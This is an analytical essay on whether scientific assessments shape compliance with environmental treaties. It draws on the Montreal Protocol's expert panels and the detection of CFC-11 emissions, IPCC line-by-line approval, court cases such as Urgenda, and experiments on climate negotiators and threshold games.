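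If 150 parties vote, and 100 of them are developing countries under Article 5, a proposal needs at least 100 votes, including at least 51 from the developing countries and at least 26 from the other 50 parties. If all the developing countries vote in favour and all the others vote against, the proposal reaches two-thirds but still fails.

The original rule gave large consumers more power because it required the support of two-thirds of the voting parties, and these supporters had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. The 1990 London amendment, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, replaced the consumption test with the two majorities. This gave developing countries as a group a veto regardless of how much they consumed, which probably made the rules more legitimate in their eyes.

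An adjustment needs no fresh ratification. A government could refuse to join a new treaty, but to escape an adjustment it would have to leave the Protocol. Each party has therefore accepted future adjustments before the assessment is written, so a later report has to persuade only enough parties to carry a decision, rather than each party separately.

Adjustments can tighten controls only on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. In London the parties used an adjustment to set an end date for the original CFCs but needed an amendment to control carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical.

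The parties to the Montreal Protocol write the rules, not the experts. The first scientific panel's terms of reference, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, required a working group of the parties to combine the panels' reports and prepare recommendations from them. The resulting decision, which the Marine Mammal Commission reprints as *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), opens by stating that the parties are acting on the basis of the Article 6 assessments. This is weak evidence that the assessments influenced the parties, because Article 2(9) requires adjustments to be based on assessments and the parties would therefore cite them in any case.

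It would be better evidence if the parties adopted a panel's numbers. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 the parties lowered a figure in the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of CFC substitutes that do less damage to ozone, from 3.1 to 2.8. At the same meeting they lowered the official measure of how strongly the pesticide methyl bromide destroys ozone from 0.7 to 0.6. The methyl bromide change put a scientific figure directly into law, but it required almost nothing of anybody, because the limits on methyl bromide were fractions of each country's past use and the same measure applied to both past and present use.

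NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, states that the assessments guided policymakers as they strengthened the Protocol, but it sponsors the assessments, so its view is not independent. The dates are consistent with NOAA's claim, since the parties changed the treaty in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1999 and 2007, each time after a new report. But the World Meteorological Organization explains that the reports are scheduled to be ready before the parties consider changes, so the sequence would look much the same even if the reports had no influence. Some reports also led to no immediate change. The chronology shows no adjustment or amendment between the reports of 2002 and 2006.

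Other parts of the treaty could also have led governments to accept deeper cuts. Article 4 in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019) restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay to comply (the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* reproduces some of the Fund's decisions). Both are plausible reasons for a developing country to join, whatever its officials thought of the science.

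### Industry experts as judges of what is feasible

Governments also needed to know whether industry could manage without the chemicals. Parson describes two attempts to find out, both made in 1979, in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article for Issues in Science and Technology. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 per cent. Supporters of deeper cuts suspected these figures were too low but lacked the technical knowledge to show it.

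Ten years later the parties to the Protocol set up what became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Its organisers decided that companies held most of the relevant knowledge, so they recruited from them. They formed separate groups for uses such as refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols. Most members came from firms that used the chemicals and therefore had to find alternatives. The organisers excluded experts from CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators did not trust them after years of obstruction.

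The groups asked narrow questions, such as whether an electronics factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs, what that would cost and how soon the factory could switch. The panel often reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed. Parson finds that these judgements usually proved accurate or somewhat cautious, and that the parties seldom disputed them.

He gives several reasons why firms sent good people. Members could work on a shared problem with experts from rival companies, protected from antitrust law, in a group that no single firm could have assembled. They learned which substitutes were coming and where new business might lie. They also gained standing among their peers. Many later urged others in their industry to switch to substitutes.

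A firm may accept a limit more readily when its own engineers have helped show that it is achievable. Firms also find it harder to claim that a substitute is impossible when a competitor has described using it.

The obligation came before the successful assessment. Parson calls it crucial that the panel began work soon after the Protocol had required a 50 per cent cut. Firms took part because they expected to need the answers. Where participants thought they could block further controls, serious experts stayed away and the reports were weak. The 1979 studies addressed a similar question for the same industries when no international limit was in force, and their conclusions matched the industry's own position. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, since ten years of technical progress also separated the studies from the panel.

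Parson reports that firms' cuts stayed so far ahead of what the Protocol required that the regulations could almost look superfluous. The argument of Downs and colleagues gives reason to be suspicious of this, because it means that many of the limits were shallow by the time they took effect. But firms were cutting early partly because they expected stricter limits, and the panel, in assessing the technology, was also helping to make the cuts cheaper.

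### The conflict of interest, and methyl bromide

The objection to this design is that people who work for a regulated industry have reasons to give biased answers. A user of a chemical may call every substitute impractical, and the maker of one substitute may find fault with the others.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* sets out the current safeguards. Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or a company. They must disclose their interests each year, including jobs, shares and patents. A member who keeps a relevant interest confidential must stay out of discussions on that topic. Colleagues can exclude a panel member from an area of work only by a three-fourths majority. Working for an interested company does not automatically disqualify anyone, and a strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. Meetings are closed to observers,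 and drafts are confidential.

Parson trusts the mix of members more than rules of this kind. The organisers chose people with overlapping expertise and opposed interests, so that members could recognise each other's exaggerations. Makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, while the firms that would have to pay wanted a slower one. This seems a better protection than disclosure, but it requires opposed interests, so it is likely to fail if everyone with the relevant knowledge would prefer to wait.

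Methyl bromide put the arrangement under more strain. Farmers used it to sterilise soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Richer countries had to end ordinary use by 2005, but a government can ask for an exemption for a "critical" use. It must determine that losing methyl bromide would cause significant market disruption, and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to the crop and its circumstances. A committee of about 20 experts under the technology panel reviews each request, publishes a recommendation, and reviews the case again after hearing from the government. The parties then decide.

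The chemical was supposed to be phased out, but for 2005 the United States asked for exemptions equal to almost 40 per cent of its 1991 use. The parties could not agree on the requests in November 2003, so they held a special meeting the following March and allowed the United States about 35 per cent.

The experts' task was harder than it had been for most CFCs. Whether an alternative works depends on the soil, the pest, the crop and local pesticide rules, so a committee has to rely heavily on data from the government that wants the exemption. Assessing market disruption also requires economic judgement, and the growers who know most about the market have the most to lose. Specialists in soil fumigation often work with growers or with companies that sell competing products. The losing side could therefore suspect the panel of favouring growers or those companies, depending on the decision.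 Such suspicion doesn't prove bias, but it lowers the panel's legitimacy with that side.

Parson's conditions for success help to explain the trouble with methyl bromide. Solvent users in 1989 expected the limit to arrive regardless and wanted help meeting it. But strawberry growers in 2003 could legally keep using methyl bromide for as long as the alternatives looked inadequate, which gave them a reason to be slow to find the alternatives adequate. By the mid-2010s, however, American exemptions had fallen to a few per cent of 1991 use or less, so the exemption procedure delayed the end of methyl bromide in farming but did not prevent it.

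### Atmospheric evidence of a violation

The Protocol relies mainly on governments to report what their industries produce. It also has a procedure for parties that miss their obligations. Victor reviewed the procedure's first six years and found that its standing committee had played a central role in managing individual cases. But a committee that works from national reports will have trouble finding unreported production.

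In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues showed that somebody was probably illegally making CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. According to official reports, production had ended by the start of 2010, so the concentration of CFC-11 in the air should have been falling faster each year, but the decline had slowed.

NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) explains how scientists measured the change. Two monitoring networks take air samples at 13 remote sites around the world. Researchers calculate global emissions from the measured concentrations and from how long CFC-11 survives in the atmosphere. To locate a source, they look for plumes of polluted air at nearby stations and trace them back using wind data. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) did this with stations in South Korea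 and Japan and found that annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes.

| Period | Global emissions of CFC-11 (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global average to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Members of the 2019 research team wrote in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* that the results "strongly suggest a violation" of the Protocol. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also tested foam from three Chinese companies and found CFC-11 in all the samples, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). The Chinese authorities disputed some of this evidence, but a Chinese embassy spokesperson had written in August 2018 that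 China would continue its crackdown on illegal production, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Science News also notes that eastern China accounted for only about 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions. The monitoring networks had too few stations to identify the source of the rest.

By 2019 emissions were back to roughly their earlier level. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, "perhaps owing to timely reporting" and to later action by Chinese industry and government.

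It is uncertain how much of the decline was a response to exposure. Production in eastern China is estimated to have declined during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have begun before the findings became public in May 2018. But global emissions stayed high through 2018 and fell sharply only in 2019, which fits a response to exposure. Both could be true if Chinese inspectors were already closing some plants and then did much more under international attention. Some illegal production may also have continued, since NOAA estimates that emissions in 2019 were 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what it would have expected without the unreported production.

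The discovery came from individual studies and long-running measurements rather than from one of the assessments published every four years. Because the treaty clearly banned production, an unexplained emission was evidence of a breach. Before 2010, the same plume over South Korea could have come from lawful production.

Measurements can also reveal damage that countries can contribute to while reporting full compliance with the Protocol. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because experts once estimated that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and expected this use to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study which found that the use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. The researchers calculate that at current rates this could delay the ozone layer's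 recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

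## What has government approval of IPCC reports achieved?

Governments have to agree the wording of the IPCC's conclusions. Delegates and authors go through the summary of each report together, sentence by sentence, and a sentence goes in only if no government blocks it. By contrast, the scientists who assess the ozone layer write their own conclusions, and governments only decide afterwards what to do about them. Defenders of the IPCC's procedure, known as line-by-line approval, argue that a government will struggle to deny a finding that its own delegates approved. Some people want to copy the procedure for AI.

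### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments, which elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects, and ways to cut emissions. IPCC (2013) sets out the steps each report goes through.

1. The bureau invites experts to a scoping meeting, where they draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to have the report at all, and agree its outline, schedule and budget.
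2. Governments and approved observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau chooses among them, and has to balance scientific views, regions, gender and experience.
3. The authors review published research and write a draft. Other experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. Governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
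5. Delegates and authors meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line.
6. Governments endorse the full report without debating its wording. By then they can no longer change it, according to a working group's outline of the *IPCC Process*, though they can put substantial disagreements on record.

The IPCC calls the last step "acceptance", which means only that governments regard the report as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject. Acceptance places no obligations on them.

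Governments therefore agree the wording of a few dozen pages out of several thousand, but they have a large say over what the rest will cover because they approve the outline before the authors start. Early in 2025 they met in Hangzhou, China, to agree the outlines for the seventh round of reports. An IPCC vice-chair, Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, complained afterwards that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).

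Hughes estimates in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a report for the designers of a panel on antimicrobial resistance, that about 120 of the 195 governments attend the plenary meetings and about 40 are actively involved in decisions and approval. Preparation also varies greatly. The final draft of a summary often reaches governments only a day or even an hour before the session, according to the book chapter *Politics of approval*, so a delegation that has not worked through the earlier drafts will struggle to follow the argument.

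### What governments could and could not change in Berlin

A dispute in Berlin in April 2014 shows how much power approval gives governments. Delegates were meeting to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The authors' draft grouped countries by income and showed how fast each group's emissions had grown. Growth had been especially rapid in upper-middle-income countries, which included China.

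Several developing countries objected to grouping countries by income. The 1992 climate convention gives heavier duties to a fixed list of developed countries, and negotiators were then working on what became the Paris Agreement. A scientific summary that grouped countries differently could have helped anyone who wanted to redraw the list. Delegates couldn't agree, so they removed the income-group graphs from the summary.

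The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that government delegates removed about three-quarters of the text in his part of the summary. He said they could reach consensus only by dropping whatever some government found awkward. He suggested calling the document a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them.

However, the delegates could not rewrite the chapters. The income-group figures stayed in the full report and in its technical summary, which governments do not approve line by line. Delegates also could not add claims that the authors thought the evidence didn't support, because the summary has to be consistent with the chapters and the authors are in the room to check. After the session, authors may adjust a chapter, but only to match the approved summary.

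Governments can leave out or soften a finding much more easily than they can invent one, which helps protect the credibility of the sentences that remain. But the sentences they are most likely to remove are about how much each country emits and how countries might cooperate. Negotiators need those findings to decide who should accept which obligation, so approval tends to make a summary less relevant to that decision.

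The rules on who may speak have also changed. Business and environmental groups could once intervene during line-by-line approval. Hughes recounts that at a 1995 session, observers saw an American industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that appeared to delay progress. The IPCC then limited this kind of participation.

### Who writes the reports

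Developing countries had doubts about the IPCC from the start. When some of them hesitated over its first report in 1990, the chairman, Bert Bolin, was largely concerned with legitimacy. He argued that many countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part, and asked whether "global credibility demands global representation".

In *Big science, small impacts—in the South?* (2001), Frank Biermann found that global assessments of climate change and biodiversity had little influence on Indian experts. Few Indians had taken part in the assessments, and the reports framed the problems in ways that did not match Indian concerns.

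The disagreement over framing was well established by then. In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, had attacked an American institute's table of national emissions. They objected that it treated methane from a poor farmer's rice field the same as carbon dioxide from a rich family's car. An Indian reader could think such a table unfair even if they accepted every measurement in it.

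Biermann's study supports the idea that legitimacy matters, but it covers only India, which also had an economic interest in resisting limits on its emissions. Indian officials might have ignored a report recommending the same cuts even if Indians had written it.

The IPCC responded with a trust fund that pays for delegates and authors from poorer countries to travel to meetings. Each working group also has a co-chair from a developing country, and each chapter should have at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. Of the 721 experts the IPCC chose in 2018 for its sixth round of reports, 44 per cent came from developing countries or economies in transition. In the current round the share is just over half, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

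These shares exaggerate how much of the work has shifted to authors from developing countries. Authors are unpaid, and Hughes reports that some of those from developing countries stop contributing as the burden grows, though their names stay on the chapter. Authors from rich countries more often have research assistants and access to journals. When meetings moved online during the pandemic, poor internet connections prevented some authors from taking part.

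Nominations have been uneven too. For the fourth assessment, published in 2007, only about half of the official contacts in developing countries nominated anyone, compared with over 90 per cent in developed countries.

Adding authors from developing countries cannot by itself settle the dispute over framing, because the IPCC reviews published research, most of which comes from richer countries. Thiagarajan Jayaraman, a scientist who represents India at the IPCC, still complains that its emissions scenarios neglect rich countries' historical emissions and poor countries' need to develop. His complaint closely resembles the one from 1991, although the author lists have changed greatly since then. The next reports will include chapters that developing countries wanted, on climate finance and on irreversible harm to particular countries. These chapters may do more for legitimacy than a further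 increase in the share of authors from developing countries.

Line-by-line approval can also exclude some governments from the final decisions. Sessions often overrun, and delegates whose travel the IPCC trust fund paid for have had to leave before the end. The remaining governments then settle the most contested sentences.

### Does approval make governments own the findings?

The argument for approval is that it leads governments to treat a report as their own. Hughes thinks this begins before the final session, because officials who comment on drafts learn the science and work out a national position. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) adds that negotiators in the UN climate talks do not usually question the view agreed in a summary. If so, approval spares them from debating the science again each year.

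This benefit concerns belief. The best evidence of an effect on obligations comes from courts, particularly a Dutch case in which an IPCC range became a legal duty.

The range appeared in the IPCC's 2007 report on cutting emissions. Its chapter on international agreements compared studies of how countries might share the work of holding greenhouse gases at about 450 parts per million, which it associated with roughly 2°C of warming. In most of the studies, developed countries as a group had to emit 25 to 40 per cent less in 2020 than in 1990.

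Governments then used the range themselves. At Bali in 2007 they cited the page in a footnote to their negotiating plan, and at Cancún in 2010 the members of the Kyoto Protocol put the figures into a decision. Neither text obliged any particular country to make the cut. The Dutch government had planned a 30 per cent cut by 2020, but in 2011 it lowered its goal to a European Union target of 20 per cent.

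The Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, sued the state. In 2015 a court in The Hague found that existing policy would cut emissions by at most 17 per cent by 2020 and ordered the state to cut them by at least 25 per cent. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, reasoning that the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the rights to life and to private and family life, obliges the Netherlands to do its part against dangerous climate change.

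To decide how large that part was, the court relied on a standard that states widely accepted. This was the IPCC range, together with the decisions that repeated it, and the court took the bottom of the range as the minimum. The government had also treated a 30 per cent cut as necessary a few years earlier, and had never properly explained why a smaller one was responsible.

The judges copied the number from the assessment, which is unusually strong evidence that an assessment can supply the content of an obligation. The duty was also fairly demanding when the first court imposed it, since it required emissions cuts at least eight percentage points larger than existing policy would have delivered. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level. The state complied partly because the government had closed a coal power station in Amsterdam several years early, and partly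 through luck, since the pandemic and mild weather also reduced emissions.

The court order requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by 25 per cent is weak evidence for line-by-line approval. The range behind that figure appeared in a chapter of the IPCC report, not in the summary that governments approved. Governments had endorsed the full report without debating its wording, and their later decisions in the climate talks gave the figure its political weight. The order also relied on a human rights treaty, and its effect depended on a government that obeys its courts. Line-by-line approval alone would not have obliged the Netherlands to make the cut.

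The range also remained in use as a moral standard. At the UN climate summit in November 2026, a Kenyan diplomat complained that developed countries had not delivered "the 25 to 40 per cent cuts the science required of them by 2020", according to Business Standard's *Energy security trumps climate action at COP31* (2026). The diplomat was using a range drawn from a comparison of studies to accuse countries, even though deciding who should cut how much depends on a view of fairness as well as on science.

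In an opinion given on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice relied mainly on IPCC reports for the causes and consequences of climate change, and treated them as the best available science. The UN General Assembly, prompted by the Pacific state of Vanuatu, had asked the court in 2023 what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges met IPCC scientists in November 2024.

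The court concluded that states have duties under treaties and customary law, which binds states because they generally follow its rules as law. A state must take as much care as the danger requires, judged partly by what the science shows. The court found that members of the Paris Agreement have agreed on 1.5°C as their main temperature goal, and that their national plans must reflect their highest possible ambition. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the breach and repair the harm.

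The Dutch judgment bound only the parties to the case, so the Netherlands was the only state that had to obey it. This advisory opinion answers a question from a UN body and is not itself binding. The duties it describes can still bind states because they come from existing law, and lawyers can cite the opinion in later cases that end in binding judgments.

Approval probably helps in such cases, since a state looks foolish if it disputes a sentence its own delegates agreed to. But judges also rely on expert reports that no government has approved, and the Dutch government did not contest the central science. A clearer test would be a case in which a state disputed a finding and lost because it had approved it, but neither the Dutch case nor the advisory opinion is one.

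### The 1.5°C report

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. They approved the report's summary in October 2018. Two months later, at the climate summit in Katowice, Poland, most governments wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused.

The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* reports that some governments feared approving the report would look like an official endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. The summit welcomed only the report's "timely completion". The United States had already said, when the IPCC finished the report, that it was not endorsing the findings.

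The four governments therefore felt very little ownership of the report. They had approved the sentences as a statement of the science but would not treat them as a reason to act. Because the climate talks also work by consensus, they could block recognition of the report without giving a scientific objection.

Their resistance also suggests that the report mattered, since governments seldom work to keep a harmless document out of a decision. The resistance did not succeed for long. At Glasgow in 2021, governments resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the International Court of Justice later relied on decisions of this kind when it identified 1.5°C as the main goal. The report may have contributed to this, but so did years of campaigning by small island states, which had pressed for 1.5°C before the IPCC assessed it.

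### The fight over the timetable

Governments now also fight over when reports will appear. Members of the Paris Agreement review their collective progress every five years in the global stocktake, and they have named the IPCC as a source of the best available science for it. The next stocktake ends at a summit in November 2028. If the seventh round of reports comes out after that, negotiators will have to rely largely on reports from 2021 and 2022.

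Governments normally agree on an IPCC timetable in a few minutes. By October 2026, however, they had failed to do so at six sessions in a row (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). At the sixth, in Addis Ababa, they narrowed the choices to four before the chair suspended the meeting. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options.

| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Cutting emissions | All out before the November 2028 summit? |
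|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | Yes |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | No |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | No |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | Yes |

All the options would deliver the physical science report in time for the stocktake. The dispute is over the other two reports, especially the one on cutting emissions, which is the most relevant to what governments should promise next. Even under the faster options, only the political phase of the stocktake could draw on all three reports, because the technical phase finishes in June 2028.

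Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the last two reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). These countries say a rushed schedule would overload reviewers and threaten the IPCC's independence. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, argues that a very quick process would not be inclusive. Russia's economy ministry adds that fitting the science to the negotiating calendar could let people use the science to promote a policy they had already chosen.

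Their opponents suspect that oil producers want to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states signed a letter criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases", according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

Authors and reviewers in poorer countries do find it hard to keep up, so the concern about inclusion is real. But if it were the main reason for delay, the poorest countries should be the keenest to wait, and mostly they are not. The group of least developed countries protested that delay would make the reports less useful to the stocktake. Zambia proposed keeping to 2028 with safeguards, such as more support and no overlapping reviews, and Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. Kenya's stance shows that inclusion can be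 a sincere reason for delay, but inclusion is a less convincing explanation for Saudi Arabia's stance.

Hughes reads disputes like this one as a sign of success, because the reports now feed directly into negotiations and are therefore worth fighting over. But requiring consensus also lets a minority of governments delay the science as well as the policy. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by setting a four-year deadline for ozone assessments, so a government cannot postpone the next one just by refusing to agree a date.

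Meanwhile, a draft decision at the November 2026 summit still praised the IPCC's work as the most solid and complete assessment of climate science, according to ABC Color's *La COP31 blinda el trabajo del IPCC* (2026). The same draft asked the IPCC to make its work programme clearer. The IPCC's members are governments, and most of them were represented at the summit, so settling the dispute was in effect left to the same governments.

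### The United States leaves

American delegations helped approve IPCC summaries for more than 30 years, including during Donald Trump's first presidency. In February 2025, at the start of his second term, the administration kept its officials away from the IPCC meeting in Hangzhou (Dawn, *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*). In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists that disputed parts of the mainstream account of climate change. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. The country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect the same month.

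The United States may still be an IPCC member on paper, because the IPCC's procedures define its members as countries that belong to the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization. But it has stopped taking part, and it was the biggest funder. Governments in Addis Ababa also failed to agree on a budget for the rest of the current round. A long-serving IPCC author warns in Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026) that the trust fund, which pays for poorer countries to attend, could run out by 2028.

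American scientists can still write for the IPCC because observer organisations may nominate authors, and a group of American universities began doing so in 2025. This helps protect the reports' credibility, but it does less to give the American government the sense of ownership that approval is supposed to create. A chapter can have excellent American authors even if no American official has read a draft or defended any part of the summary.

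The American case is close to a direct test of whether approval restrains later governments, and the result is discouraging. Three decades of approved summaries did not stop a new administration from disputing the science or withdrawing, and the approvals themselves brought no penalty. The Dutch government also changed its position, in 2011, but a court was able to enforce a human rights treaty against it and used the IPCC range to help decide how much the treaty required.

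## How strong is the evidence that a legitimate assessment raises compliance?

The Dutch and American cases suggest different answers, and two countries are too few to show what usually happens. Researchers have also run surveys and experiments and compared dozens of treaties, but none of these studies measures whether states or firms comply better with a rule when they judge the assessment behind it to be fair. Each tests only part of the five-step chain from believing a finding to complying with a rule.

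### Fairness and policy impact

The closest thing to a direct test of the framework comes from conservation research on ecosystem services, which are the benefits people get from nature, such as the protection mangroves give a coast. *Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016) compared salience, credibility and legitimacy as predictors of whether research affected policy.

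According to the University of Vermont, where Ricketts works, the team studied 15 policy decisions around the world. In each, researchers had used the same scientific tool, InVEST, to inform a plan or policy. The results included new coastal preservation laws and better protection for species. The team surveyed decision-makers, had experts review the cases, and looked at how often researchers had emailed, phoned or met the people involved.

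The legitimacy of research predicted its impact, but its credibility was not a significant predictor. Decision-makers were more likely to see research as unbiased when the researchers had met landowners, conservation groups or businesses.

This supports the framework's claim that fairness matters, but it is weak evidence that credibility doesn't matter. With 15 cases, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.51 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Credibility may also have varied little, because every project used the same tool. If all the decision-makers thought the science was good enough, differences in credibility could not explain why some projects had more impact than others.

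The direction of cause is also uncertain, which is the usual problem with asking officials about research they have already used. The study measured an effect on policy decisions, which corresponds to writing a rule, and does not show whether landowners or companies then obeyed the new laws.

Many researchers measure only officials' opinions, which are even further removed from compliance. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* explains that it is hard to demonstrate the effect of one piece of knowledge on a decision with so many influences, but fairly easy to ask decision-makers for their views.

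### How far negotiators move towards a forecast

Belief is the first step from assessment to compliance. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) tested this step in *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, for which they interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 climate summit in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation.

1. Each policymaker estimated the chances that global warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2 and 3°C, between 3 and 4°C, or above 4°C.
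2. The interviewers then showed them a graph of what the main climate models predicted for one particular path of future emissions.
3. The policymakers estimated the chances again, this time assuming that emissions followed that path.

The graph in effect showed the answer to the last question, so the sensible reply was to repeat the forecast unless a policymaker had private knowledge about the models. Only 19 per cent came close to doing so. Another 61 per cent moved towards the forecast, and 18 per cent kept all their original estimates. On average, the policymakers gave more weight to their earlier views than to the models.

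The researchers repeated the test with 140 European business students, who had trained to represent countries in a simulated climate negotiation. The students started from similar estimates but moved closer to the forecasts, and 25 per cent adopted them almost exactly.

One possible reason is that the policymakers were more confident in their first estimates. The active negotiators also stayed further from the forecasts than the other policymakers in Paris, and may have been reluctant to contradict their country's position. Some of the apparent stubbornness could be a misunderstanding. Negotiators who doubted that emissions would follow the path in the question may have estimated how much warming they expected overall instead.

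The policymakers also generally moved closer to the forecast when the graph showed a dot for every model than when it showed only the average and range. Yet they rated the different graphs as equally credible. Changing a graph can therefore change what negotiators believe without changing how credible they say the information is, so research that relies on asking them may miss the effect.

The experiment by Bosetti and colleagues shows that even experienced users may only partly believe a clear forecast. The researchers did not ask whether the policymakers thought the forecasts were produced fairly, or follow what the policymakers did in the negotiations.

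### Why a known threshold can stop free-riding

Governments that believe a finding may still leave others to pay for acting on it. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested whether more precise knowledge of a danger would change this. In the experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game for real money in groups of ten.

Each player started with €31. They could spend up to €11 of it on chips, buying up to ten cheap ones at 10 cents each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. They kept the other €20, minus any losses. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. But if the group contributed too few chips in total, every player lost €15, which represented a catastrophe.

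A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns only 5 to them, although the group as a whole receives 50. Without the threat of catastrophe, a selfish player would contribute nothing and still collect the returns from the others' chips. If everyone free-rides in this way, they all end up poorer than if they had all contributed.

In the first version of the game, the players knew that they needed exactly 150 chips to avert the catastrophe. If everybody gives 15, each player spends €6, receives €7.50 and finishes with €32.50. If one player gives nothing, the total falls to 135. That player saves €6 but receives only €6.75 from the others' chips, loses €15 in the catastrophe and finishes with €22.75, almost €10 less than if they had given 15.

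A player who expects the others to give nothing should also give nothing, because nobody can reach 150 alone. The known threshold therefore creates two stable outcomes, one where the players reach 150 and one where they all give nothing, and they need only agree to aim for the first. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such a situation "nature herself enforces an agreement".

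In another version, the players knew only that the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each chip in that range cuts the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip then costs a player €1 but returns only 20 cents to that player, the usual 5 cents plus 15 cents from the lower risk of losing €15. The ten players together gain €2. The group would therefore do best to contribute 200 chips, even though each player would earn more by leaving the expensive ones to the others.

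| Threshold | Each of the others gives | One player gives | That player's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: 150 | 15 | 15 | €32.50 |
| Known: 150 | 15 | 0 | €22.75 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 20 | 20 | €30.00 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 20 | 10 | €38.00 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 10 | 10 | €20.00 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 10 | 0 | €20.50 |

When the threshold is uncertain, a player gains €8 by holding back ten expensive chips while everyone else gives 20. But if all players do this, the total falls to 100 and catastrophe is certain. Even the cheap chips are then no longer worth giving, so selfish players would give nothing and finish with €16 each.

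The students were more generous than that, but the groups still failed. Each player had announced a non-binding pledge before contributing. There were ten groups in each version of the game.

| What was uncertain | Average pledge (chips) | Average contribution (chips) | Players who kept their pledge | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
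| The size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, between €10 and €20, did not hurt cooperation. This makes sense, because even a loss of €10 would leave a player who cheated with €27.75, less than the €32.50 from cooperating. Uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse. The players pledged slightly more than before but gave about half of what they pledged.

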